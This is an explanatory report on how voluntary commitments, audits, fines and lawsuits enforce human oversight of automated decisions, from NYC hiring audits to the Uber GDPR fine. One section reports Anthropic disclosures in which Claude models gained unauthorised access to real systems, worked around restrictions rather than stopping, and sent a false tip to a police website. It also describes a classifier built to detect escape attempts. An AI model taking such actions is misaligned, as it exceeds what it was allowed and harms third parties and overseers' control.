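Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, while a bad audit could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Of the 386 impact ratios that employers had published, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many products on the market fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Wright and colleagues' evidence is consistent with employers publishing good results and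 hiding bad ones, but doesn't prove it.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a later search that took hundreds of hours. By November 2024 it had found 116 audits, more than earlier searches, but they covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The paper cites an industry report that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. The gap between 2% and 98% hints at evasion but doesn't measure it, because tracking software may only store applications. Some employers or auditors had also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers knew of no public collection kept by the city, so an earlier result could be lost unless somebody had saved a copy.

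The audits that employers do publish can give unwarranted reassurance. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the required calculations leave these applicants out. Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits reported ratios consistent with the 0.8 rule, but that the software could often have violated it once the missing applicants were taken into account. An employer may therefore publish the required audit without knowing whether its software discriminates.

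One company told Wright and colleagues that, to comply with the law, it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the law doesn't require an audit of the human recruiters who took over. The researchers think the law's main benefit may be that it makes employers discuss what their software does and whether they need it.

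### The city's own checks

An audit by the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had written a workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither when it decided whether companies had broken the law.

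A review of published audits would miss any employer that had wrongly decided it was exempt, because that employer would have published nothing. The department relied on complaints to find such employers. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the department.

The department also asks people who complain to give the name and type of the software and explain the suspected violation. An applicant whose employer sent no notice may not know that software scored her at all, so a complete failure to comply with the law is the hardest violation to report.

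The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the software. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. A demonstration could show an inspector things that a website search can't, such as whether recruiters ever see the applicants the software ranks last.

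### Promises to the White House

New York's employers could at least face a fine if they misjudged the law. Companies that made promises to the White House in 2023 faced no penalty for breaking them. Fifteen AI companies signed that year and Apple joined in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

- test models for dangers, using both their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and each other
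- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- use AI on major social problems

None of these commitments requires a person to review automated decisions. How well the companies kept them is evidence about voluntary compliance in general, but only indirect evidence about human oversight and fallback.

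In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays people who find flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers separately answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

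The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best with 25 out of 30 (83.3%), and Apple did worst with 4 out of 30 (13.3%), though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. No company met every part of its promises in public.

A company could score zero without breaking a promise, because a zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%.) Some of the 11 may have had strong security and preferred not to describe it to potential thieves. As in New York, a lack of public evidence could mean that a company had failed to keep a commitment, had a good reason for secrecy,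 or had made a commitment that hardly applied to it, since some of the signatories mostly don't develop models.

Other scores were generous. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either, and most of those got full marks for that reason. The eight that made such models averaged 83.9%. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for a helpful step even when they did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

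The companies did best on promises that suited their business. All 16 published their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the test for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. Those agreements are a good example of voluntary outside scrutiny because the institute doesn't have to rely on the companies' own accounts.

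None of this shows how much the promises changed what companies did. The study has no comparison group of companies that didn't sign, and no scores from before the promises. Part of its search covered company actions since the start of 2023, but the first companies didn't sign until July, so some of the credited work may have come before the promises. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to what the White House asked for.

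The 2023 promises probably still had some effect. A year after they were made, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories about their progress, and six replied. Wang and colleagues summarise its findings as real steps on testing and watermarking but less evidence of progress on public reporting. They recommend that future promises define success and require each company to publish a report within, for example, six months. Such a report could also state what the company would have done anyway, which the 2023 promises left unclear.

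### Codes and confessions in 2026

A company can write its own rules without agreeing them with a government. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

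The draft therefore can't yet be evidence of changed behaviour. Outsiders can compare later models with it, and one of its rules, that a model must stop when told to, is easy to test. But Microsoft wrote the rules, can revise them, and will decide how to train its models to follow them. The code also covers only the model, so a benefits agency could use one that follows every rule and still give its caseworkers 72 seconds per claim.

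Microsoft invites some outside scrutiny. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes an alliance with 18 universities to look for weaknesses in AI systems. Outside researchers can find problems that the company has missed, which is useful even if they can't force the company to fix them.

Self-policing is harder when it means reporting one's own failures, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did at the end of July 2026. It disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

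Anthropic called the models' actions in these incidents misaligned but narrow in scope. The models had kept to the exercises they were given and had not tried to hide what they did, and the company thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But it also reported that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when it edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Anthropic published that transcript, so other researchers can check at least part of its reasoning.

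A second disclosure followed on 9 October. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Microsoft's draft code would forbid the company's own models from working around restrictions. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

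In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. If a detective had followed it up, it could have wasted police time or, if it named anyone, cast suspicion on an innocent person. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

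The police could hardly have discovered on their own that an AI model had sent the tip, so they depended on Anthropic to find this out and tell them. This is a strong argument for voluntary disclosure but also a reason for caution, because outsiders learn only about the incidents that a company looks for, recognises and decides to report. Anthropic's public account would have looked better if the company had never searched the relevant records.

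The company's choice of where to search matters for the same reason. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes running automated monitors over records of recent internal evaluations. In the evaluations that used Anthropic's own isolation software, the company found no case of a model breaking through it to reach forbidden outside resources, though models had used various faulty settings. The search covered models that Anthropic had not yet released. Haiku 4.5 had been on the market since 2025, so a search with those limits would probably not have found the police tip.

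Anthropic changed its conduct after these incidents. It built a classifier that checks for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. After the incidents it reported in October, the company also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is more substantial than publishing a new principle, since a model without internet access can't send anything to the police. But the suspension is voluntary, and Anthropic can decide when to lift it.

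## Why does voluntary enforcement weaken these safeguards, and when is it enough?

Anthropic accepted the cost of cutting its internal tests off from the internet. An organisation that considers only money would pay for a safeguard such as human oversight if:

**cost of oversight < chance of detection × penalty + expected loss of reputation**

Suppose an agency's software refuses 300,000 claims a year. A caseworker who costs $40 an hour needs ten minutes to check a refusal properly, so checking them all takes 50,000 hours and costs $2 million. The fine for not checking is $20 million, but the regulator has only a 2% chance of finding out, so the expected fine is $0.4 million. Leaving reputation aside, the agency saves an average of $1.6 million a year by skipping the checks.

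Compliance would pay if the chance of detection rose above 10%, if the fine rose above $100 million, or if both rose by less, for example to 6% and $40 million. Damage to the agency's reputation could also make compliance pay, but at a 2% chance of exposure the damage would have to exceed $80 million. A large retailer might lose that much in sales after a scandal, but a benefits agency makes no sales and its claimants can't go elsewhere.

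Voluntary enforcement carries no outside penalty, so reputation is the only incentive to take on the burden of these safeguards. US federal agencies were in much the same position at their April 2026 deadline, because the White House memo specified no penalty for missing it.

Money isn't the only motive, since many managers want to pay people what they are owed. Good review can also save an organisation the cost of appeals and lawsuits, and a fine deters a public agency less if taxpayers end up paying it. The calculation therefore shows which choice an agency has a financial incentive to make, but it can't predict what a particular agency will do.

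### Why human oversight is easy to fake

An agency can also review each refusal only briefly. If its caseworkers spend 72 seconds on each one, reviewing all 300,000 refusals costs only $240,000 a year, and a visiting inspector will see reviewers at work. Suppose the regulator has a 30% chance of catching an agency with no reviewers, but still only a 2% chance of noticing that the reviews are worthless.

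| The agency's choice | Cost of review | Expected fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewers | $0 | $6 million | $6 million |
| 72 seconds per refusal | $0.24 million | $0.4 million | $0.64 million |
| Ten minutes per refusal | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |

The fine is large enough that the agency hires reviewers, but too small for it to give them time to review properly. Proper review is the cheapest choice only if the fine exceeds $88 million.

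*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) identifies the same difficulty in the EU's AI Act. A regulator can see that an organisation has appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether that person could override the system in practice. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Checking only the clinicians' qualifications would not have revealed this.

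Review also costs money on every case, whereas an employer can pay for a bias audit once a year. An agency that handles twice as many claims needs twice as many hours of review. Managers under pressure to cut costs can save money immediately by shortening each review, and the people harmed by this are outside the organisation.

Those people rarely put much pressure on the agency. If 10% of the 300,000 refusals are wrong and each costs a claimant $500, the claimants lose $15 million in total, more than seven times the cost of proper review, and the agency keeps the money it should have paid out. But hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $500, and many won't know that the refusal was wrong or that software made it.

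### Can a company put money behind its promise?

If outsiders can't tell whether a company's human review is any good, the company could try to convince them that it is by promising to pay when the review fails. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, models when this could work in contracts between businesses.

Imagine a firm that sells audits drafted by AI and says that its human experts can step in when the AI gets something wrong. The client can't tell whether the experts are capable of it. A firm with good experts would seldom have to pay for a failed audit, while a firm that was bluffing would have to pay often, so a large enough promise separates the two. The firm must have the money or insurance to keep the promise, and a court must be willing to enforce it. The promise must also be large enough to compensate the client for failures that the client can't prove:

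**smallest useful promise = value of the contract ÷ chance of proving a failure**

If the contract is worth $100,000 and the client can prove half of all failures, the firm has to promise at least $200,000. Likewise, the fine in the benefits example had to be large because the regulator would usually miss the breach.

Failures are harder to prove when the people checking the work rely on the same AI model that produced it, since they may repeat its mistakes. Suppose the client could prove 85% of failures with an independent check, but checkers who use the same model miss 40% of those. The client can then prove only 51% of failures, and the amount promised has to be nearly twice the value of the contract.

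Courts may refuse to enforce a promise that large. American courts generally limit agreed damages to a reasonable estimate of the loss. Since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, English courts can enforce more if the amount isn't out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that keeping capable humans behind an AI system could count as such an interest, but only if the promise would separate good firms from bluffers. Whether the promise would separate them depends on how much the parties expect courts to enforce, so the argument is circular.

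Because of this circularity, the same market can settle in two states. In Bauer's figures for England, a court that recognises the interest enforces four times the loss, and one that doesn't enforces the loss alone. Suppose firms and clients expect courts to enforce twice the loss on average. That is enough to separate good firms from bad in about 46% of cases, so courts enforce an average of 0.46 × 4 + 0.54 × 1, or about 2.4 times the loss. Expectations then rise until they reach four times the loss. But if people initially expect 1.5 times the loss, almost no cases qualify, and expectations fall to the loss alone. The tipping point is 1.77 times the loss. When people expect courts to enforce only the loss, no promise can show that the experts are good unless every failure can be proved.

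Losing insurance can push a market past the tipping point. In January 2026 insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI, which reduced what firms could credibly promise to pay. In the model, if firms can cover only 1.5 times a contract's value for three periods, expectations fall below the tipping point and keep falling even after the insurance returns. A computer check confirms the core of this reasoning, but not whether its assumptions hold.

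Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human fallback as a legitimate interest. The English figures are calibrated from legal sources and an earlier paper, not estimated from a sample of contracts. Firms might also avoid the problem by writing the payment into the contract as a price adjustment, which courts don't review as a penalty. The model covers only damages that businesses agree between themselves. It includes no regulator, so it can't be used to work out how large an EU fine should be. It also includes no claimant like the refused woman, who has no contract with the agency to enforce.

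Part of the argument still applies to her case. Putting money at stake makes a promise of human review believable only if someone can prove that the review failed. The logs the AI Act will require could therefore matter as much as the size of its fines.

### What happened in the chemical industry

Other industries have tried policing themselves long enough to show results. The American chemical industry is an especially useful example because US law requires factories to report their toxic emissions, so researchers can compare what companies promised with what they did.

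In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Its main trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash, who studies industry codes like this one, finds that they have emerged in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

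Responsible Care had more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress, and in its first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Most rules on human oversight also set no standard for results. They require a trained reviewer but don't say how many errors she must catch.

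King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members did not clean up faster than non-members, and in some analyses they were slower.

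The evidence that members were slower is fairly weak. The gap disappeared in a test that controlled for fixed differences between companies, although that test relied on the few companies that joined or left the programme. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. It is safer to conclude that the programme had no visible benefit for emissions than that it made them worse.

The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so companies were able to improve. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more for non-members, by making campaigners and others pay attention to them.

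Responsible Care may have worked better for safety than for pollution. Other economists later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% but made accidents less likely, by more than two thirds in one of their estimates. This would fit the incentive calculation, because an explosion is easy to notice and destroys the company's own property. A benefits agency's wrongful refusals are more like the pollution, which is harder to notice and mostly harms other people.

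Companies with poor records had good reasons to join. King and Lenox describe membership as a possible "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. A member sued after an accident could also cite the programme as evidence that it had followed accepted practice and had not been negligent. An agency could use a certificate for "human-reviewed decisions" in the same way.

Expelling members who break the rules may keep heavy polluters out of voluntary programmes. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises Lenox and Nash's comparison of four trade association programmes, covering more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Heavier polluters tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling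 members. With only four programmes to compare, Lenox and Nash could only speculate that the expulsions made the difference.

Responsible Care eventually got stricter. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, an article from Tuck School of Business, King credits the industry with responding constructively to the 2000 study by adding outside verification and a system for disciplining members. King thought early research on the changes looked encouraging.

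Certification by an outside body became compulsory in 2005, but later studies found little sign that it helped. In *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Certifiers look for procedures, and a company can have all of them without polluting less.

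### Symbolic compliance

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman described how organisations come to adopt the right procedures without achieving the intended results. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) examines how employers responded to US civil rights law, which banned discrimination but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Employers set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, partly to show that they took the law seriously. King and Lenox note that Edelman also found that more visible organisations were the most likely to adopt formal grievance procedures.

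These structures could help employees. A grievance office, for example, may have staff who fight for the people who come to it. But an employer could also open one and carry on hiring and promoting as before. Edelman's later work showed that American judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of compliance without asking whether they worked. The same could happen with human oversight if courts accept a reviewer's signature as proof of a review. The Amsterdam court that ruled against Uber refused to do this.

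Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested when organisations keep such promises. They studied American industrial plants that had committed to policing their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because plants that volunteered without one were more sincere.

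Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to meet their commitments. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reform a failing agency through a voluntary code. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement by deterrence.

### The case for voluntary rules

An organisation can adopt a voluntary rule much faster than a parliament can pass a law. The agency that refused the woman's claim doesn't have to wait for the EU's postponed duties on high-risk AI to take effect. It could decide today that its software may not refuse a claim when two income records conflict, which would help her now, when she needs the money for rent.

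Legislators also don't yet know which rules to write. Ten minutes per case may be far too long for a duplicate application and far too short for a disability claim. If agencies try different workloads and screen designs, they can find out what helps reviewers before a law fixes the details for everyone. But others can learn from these trials only if the agencies publish them, including the ones that fail.

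Regulators have limits too. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says competition enforcers came to accept that they lacked the resources and expertise to fine-tune every market. In *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, Pitofsky (1998), then the FTC's chairman, expected legitimate self-regulation to become more important as the economy grew faster than government regulation. His point is probably stronger today because software has since spread into so many decisions.

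Perhaps the best argument for voluntary rules is that they can become binding without new legislation. For example, UnitedHealth's promise that people would make decisions about care is now the basis of a claim for breach of contract. A government buying software can also make a vendor's voluntary standard a term of the contract.

However, buyers have to check that suppliers comply. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied Chinese firms certified under international management standards. The firms' actual compliance depended partly on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from those customers. A promise of human review in a procurement contract will do little if the buyer never checks how the reviewers work.

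Lenox suggests that governments could also favour members of a voluntary scheme when awarding contracts, or reduce their fines, as long as the scheme removes members that don't comply. Otherwise the government would be rewarding firms for joining a scheme that hides non-compliance.

Negligence law can also give a voluntary rule some legal force. If most hospitals have a doctor check an AI diagnosis before treatment, a court may treat this as evidence of what a careful hospital does, and a hospital that skips the check will be harder to defend. But if the common practice is a ten-second glance, a hospital can cite that practice in its defence. Courts may then enforce a standard no higher than what the industry was already doing.

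Some voluntary schemes seem to get results with an outside enforcer behind them. ASAE's *How We’re Elevating Trust Through Industry Self-Regulation at BBB National Programs* (2025) describes a body that polices advertising by direct selling companies, whose salespeople sell to customers personally. In five years, it secured the removal of more than 7,000 misleading claims about earnings and more than 2,500 about products, and referred 29 cases to the FTC. The author works for the organisation that runs the scheme, and the figures don't show how many misleading claims remained. Advertising is also much easier to police than human review, because anyone can read an advertisement and see whether the company has taken it down.

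### When persuasion works

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a way to combine voluntary compliance with punishment. They drew a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the wide base, and the regulator tries it first and uses it most. Warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties come next, in that order, and the loss of a licence to operate is at the narrow top. The regulator moves up if an organisation refuses to cooperate and comes back down once it starts cooperating.

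Suppose a data protection authority learns that the agency's caseworkers have 72 seconds per claim. It could first explain why this is too short and ask for a plan. If nothing changed, it could issue a formal warning, then a fine, and finally an order to stop using the software for refusals. Starting gently suits an agency that misjudged its workload and wants to fix the problem. An immediate fine might make that agency defensive and lead its staff to keep fewer records.

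Persuasion can also influence an agency that cares only about money, if the agency believes the authority may return and fine it. Before the authority's visit, the chance of detection was 2% and the expected fine was $0.4 million. After a warning, the authority knows where to look. If it has a 50% chance of coming back and finding the same problem, the expected fine rises to $10 million, and proper review, at $2 million, is cheaper.

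The American nuclear industry had such an arrangement, in which power companies ran their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and a government regulator could intervene. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite research describing the institute as highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The threat of a shutdown may not have been the only reason for this success, because the industry also had unusually few companies and little price competition.

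Penalties for a few offenders can also protect the many organisations that comply willingly. *Policing pollution*, a 1994 study of Responsible Care by the Australian law professor Neil Gunningham, argues that most firms' voluntary compliance may depend on enforcing the rules against a minority of free riders. An insurer that pays for careful review will find it hard to keep doing so if its competitors are free to save money by only pretending to review.

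The pyramid works less well if the regulator can't tell whether an organisation has changed. The agency could respond to the authority's advice with a new training course and a well-written policy, but still give its caseworkers 72 seconds per claim. An authority that read only the documents would mistake this for cooperation and return to milder measures. Escalation also requires repeated contact with each organisation, which an authority can't manage when it oversees thousands.

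Voluntary enforcement can be enough where customers can check the result themselves. If a shop's software wrongly refuses a refund on a pair of shoes, the customer knows at once, has lost little, and can complain publicly or shop elsewhere, so the shop has a good commercial reason to keep its promise that a person will look at the case. Someone waiting for unemployment benefit can't take the claim to another agency or see how long the caseworker spent on it. If the agency makes the same promise, someone outside it must be able to check whether the agency keeps it and enforce it.

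## What does outside enforcement achieve, and how can oversight be checked?

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software cut off drivers' income without involving a person. It is the second-largest GDPR fine so far, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta for transferring Facebook users' data to the United States.

### The fine on Uber

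Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected signs of fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. It also deactivated the accounts of drivers whom customers rated too low, and persistently low ratings could make the deactivation permanent. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

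In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, took the complaints of 171 drivers to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority led the investigation and the CNIL assisted. On 17 August 2026 the Dutch authority decided to fine Uber, and it confirmed the fine publicly four days later. It found that Uber had broken Article 22's prohibition and had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) cites the "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

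Uber disputes part of the finding and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that few drivers were affected (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

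The figure of 126 drivers is a poor guide to the scale of the problem because it covers only one year and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, points out that the Dutch authority hasn't published its own count. The fine depends on the company's size as well as the harm. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover, and Uber's fine is about 1.85% of its €44.5 billion turnover in 2025. If each of the 126 drivers had lost €20,000, a fine equal to their losses would be about €2.5 million, or roughly half an hour of Uber's turnover.

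So Article 22 is enforceable, at least until the appeal court rules, but the fine came six years after the complaint. The same complaint had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024 for other breaches, and Rijo reports that those fines are also unresolved. Sterling notes that courts often reduce or reverse large fines on technology companies after years of appeals. The authority's findings stop at 2022, so the investigation may have helped end the practice, but the fine probably didn't.

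The money from a fine goes to the state. A driver whom the software wrongly suspended in 2019 gets no back pay from it.

The case also gives little guidance on how good a human review has to be. The authority found no human review at all, so it didn't need to decide whether ten seconds or ten minutes would have been enough. Uber now says that people review suspensions and that drivers can dispute them. Someone would have to examine those reviews to find out whether they are better than the ones in Kraków, which the Amsterdam appeal court found little more than symbolic.

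### What a lawsuit won in Idaho

Americans can also challenge a government body's automated decision under the US Constitution, which forbids the state to take away someone's property without due process of law. Courts treat benefits that a person already receives as property. *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action by adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho, shows how closely a court can examine the software behind such a decision.

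About 3,600 people were in an Idaho programme that paid for care at home instead of in an institution. An assessor visited each person every year, filled in a six-page form and entered the answers into software, which calculated a budget. For one woman, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and made further adjustments for her other answers. In 2011 the state cut many people's budgets. It refused to disclose the formula, which it called a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the plaintiffs.

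The lawsuit forced the state to disclose its formula, and the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state had built it. Officials began with 3,512 participants' records but could use only 733, because the others had missing, mismatched or unbelievable data, such as a budget of $24 million. They estimated the software gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. They knew they should recalculate the formula every year but hadn't done so, and they had never checked how many people actually received too little.

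The department had once let a person reconsider the software's figure. It raised 62% of the budgets it reconsidered, and then abolished the procedure. The 62% gave officials good reason to test the software, though it isn't an error rate, for the same reason that a reversal rate isn't.

The appeal that remained had several faults:

- Reviewers could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which no written rule defined, and didn't explain their refusals.
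- Hearing officers could send a case back but couldn't change the budget.
- Participants couldn't use their own assessment booklets as evidence, because a publisher held the copyright. They therefore had no way to prove that an assessor had scored them wrongly.
- Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and many had nobody whom the state would pay to help them appeal.

American courts decide what due process requires by weighing the person's potential loss, the risk of error under the current procedure and how much a further safeguard would reduce it, and the safeguard's cost to the government. The Idaho court found that a few points in the booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars, and that this outweighed the publisher's possible losses. It ordered the department to plan how it would improve the software and test it regularly. The department also had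 to define "health and safety", give reasons, let participants use the booklets, and find each person a competent helper before confirming a cut.

The court therefore did more to address the quality of the decisions than the Dutch authority had to in Uber's case. The plaintiffs also received money while the case continued. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* says participants' budgets will stay at their highest level since July 2011 until a new method is ready. The department now pays trained helpers to assist with appeals.

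But Idaho still doesn't have the new method. The state settled in 2016 and agreed to finish it by 2020, then missed a final deadline in 2022, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who reports to the judge, to speed up the work. In November 2025, nearly fourteen years after the plaintiffs sued, the ACLU of Idaho still described the new system as unfinished.

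The case also had the harmful side effect of discouraging tests of the software. A manager testified that the department had always meant to test it regularly, but stopped on legal advice because of the lawsuit. Test results could have helped the plaintiffs. An agency that expects to be in court may choose not to measure its error rate unless a law or a judge requires it to.

### Suing for compensation

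The constitutional rule binds governments, so Uber's drivers need a different kind of claim, and the GDPR lets people sue for compensation. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers get their data, told Sterling that it was preparing a class action. If 1,000 drivers each lost €600 during a week's suspension, their losses would total €600,000, enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. The Dutch findings could make the drivers' case easier if they are upheld on Uber's appeal.

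Private suits can also move faster than regulators. The drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam won their appeal in 2023, three years before the fine, and the court did examine what the reviewers contributed. But people can sue only if they suspect that software made the decision and can find someone to represent them. A law can also rule out private suits, as SB 947 does by leaving enforcement to Californian officials.

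### The 2027 check on hiring software

Job applicants are especially unlikely to complain, because rejection emails rarely mention software. European regulators plan to examine hiring software without waiting for complaints. On 11 November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decision-making in recruitment as the subject of its sixth coordinated enforcement action. In these actions, which the board set up in 2020, national authorities examine the same subject at the same time. The 2027 action will cover tools that screen candidates and focus on Article 22 and people's right of access to information about these decisions.

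The action has no results yet. Each authority can choose whether to take part, so one that is short of staff may stay out. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, a blog post from a company that sells compliance software, adds that the regulators haven't published their method, which could be a questionnaire or a guide for audits. Some authorities may only gather facts, and others may open investigations.

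A questionnaire would be a weaker check than an inspection of the system's logs, because an employer can truthfully answer that a recruiter makes every decision even if the software hides low-ranked candidates from the recruiter's normal view. Privacy Track points out that such a tool can determine who is excluded without ever issuing a rejection. An inspector could use the logs to see how many of the 400 lowest-ranked applications anyone opened.

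### How an inspector could test human oversight

An inspector first has to know what the overseers are supposed to achieve. Gaube and colleagues describe three levels. The least demanding is handover, where people take over when the system fails. Next is error detection, where people have to notice wrong outputs and decide whether to override them. The most demanding is synergy, where people and the system together do better than either would alone.

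To test handover, the inspector can have the agency switch off its software for a morning and see whether caseworkers can still work out entitlements from the rules. The inspector should choose the staff, because the agency could otherwise game the test by keeping two experts on call for the day. To test synergy, the inspector can compare how accurately the software, the caseworkers, and the two together decide the same cases. The inspector should draw these cases at random, because the agency could otherwise make the combination look good by supplying cases on which its software does badly.

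The most direct way to test whether caseworkers catch errors is to plant wrong decisions in their normal queue. The inspector might invent 50 claimants whose employers reported their last pay under the wrong month. Because the claimants are invented, no real person loses money if a caseworker misses the mistake. The inspector should also include some invented claims with correct decisions, to measure false alarms. If caseworkers catch 30 of the 50 errors, their hit rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. With 200 planted errors and the same hit rate, the range would be about 53% to 67%.

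Reviewers may look harder if every fifth case is wrong, so planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. If one case in 100 contains a planted error, a test with 200 errors requires 20,000 cases. Fifty caseworkers who spend ten minutes on each case would need about two weeks to review them all. Managers can spoil the test by warning staff, cutting their workload while it runs, or suggesting errors that are easy to spot. To guard against this, the inspector can base the errors on real complaints and keep the dates secret.

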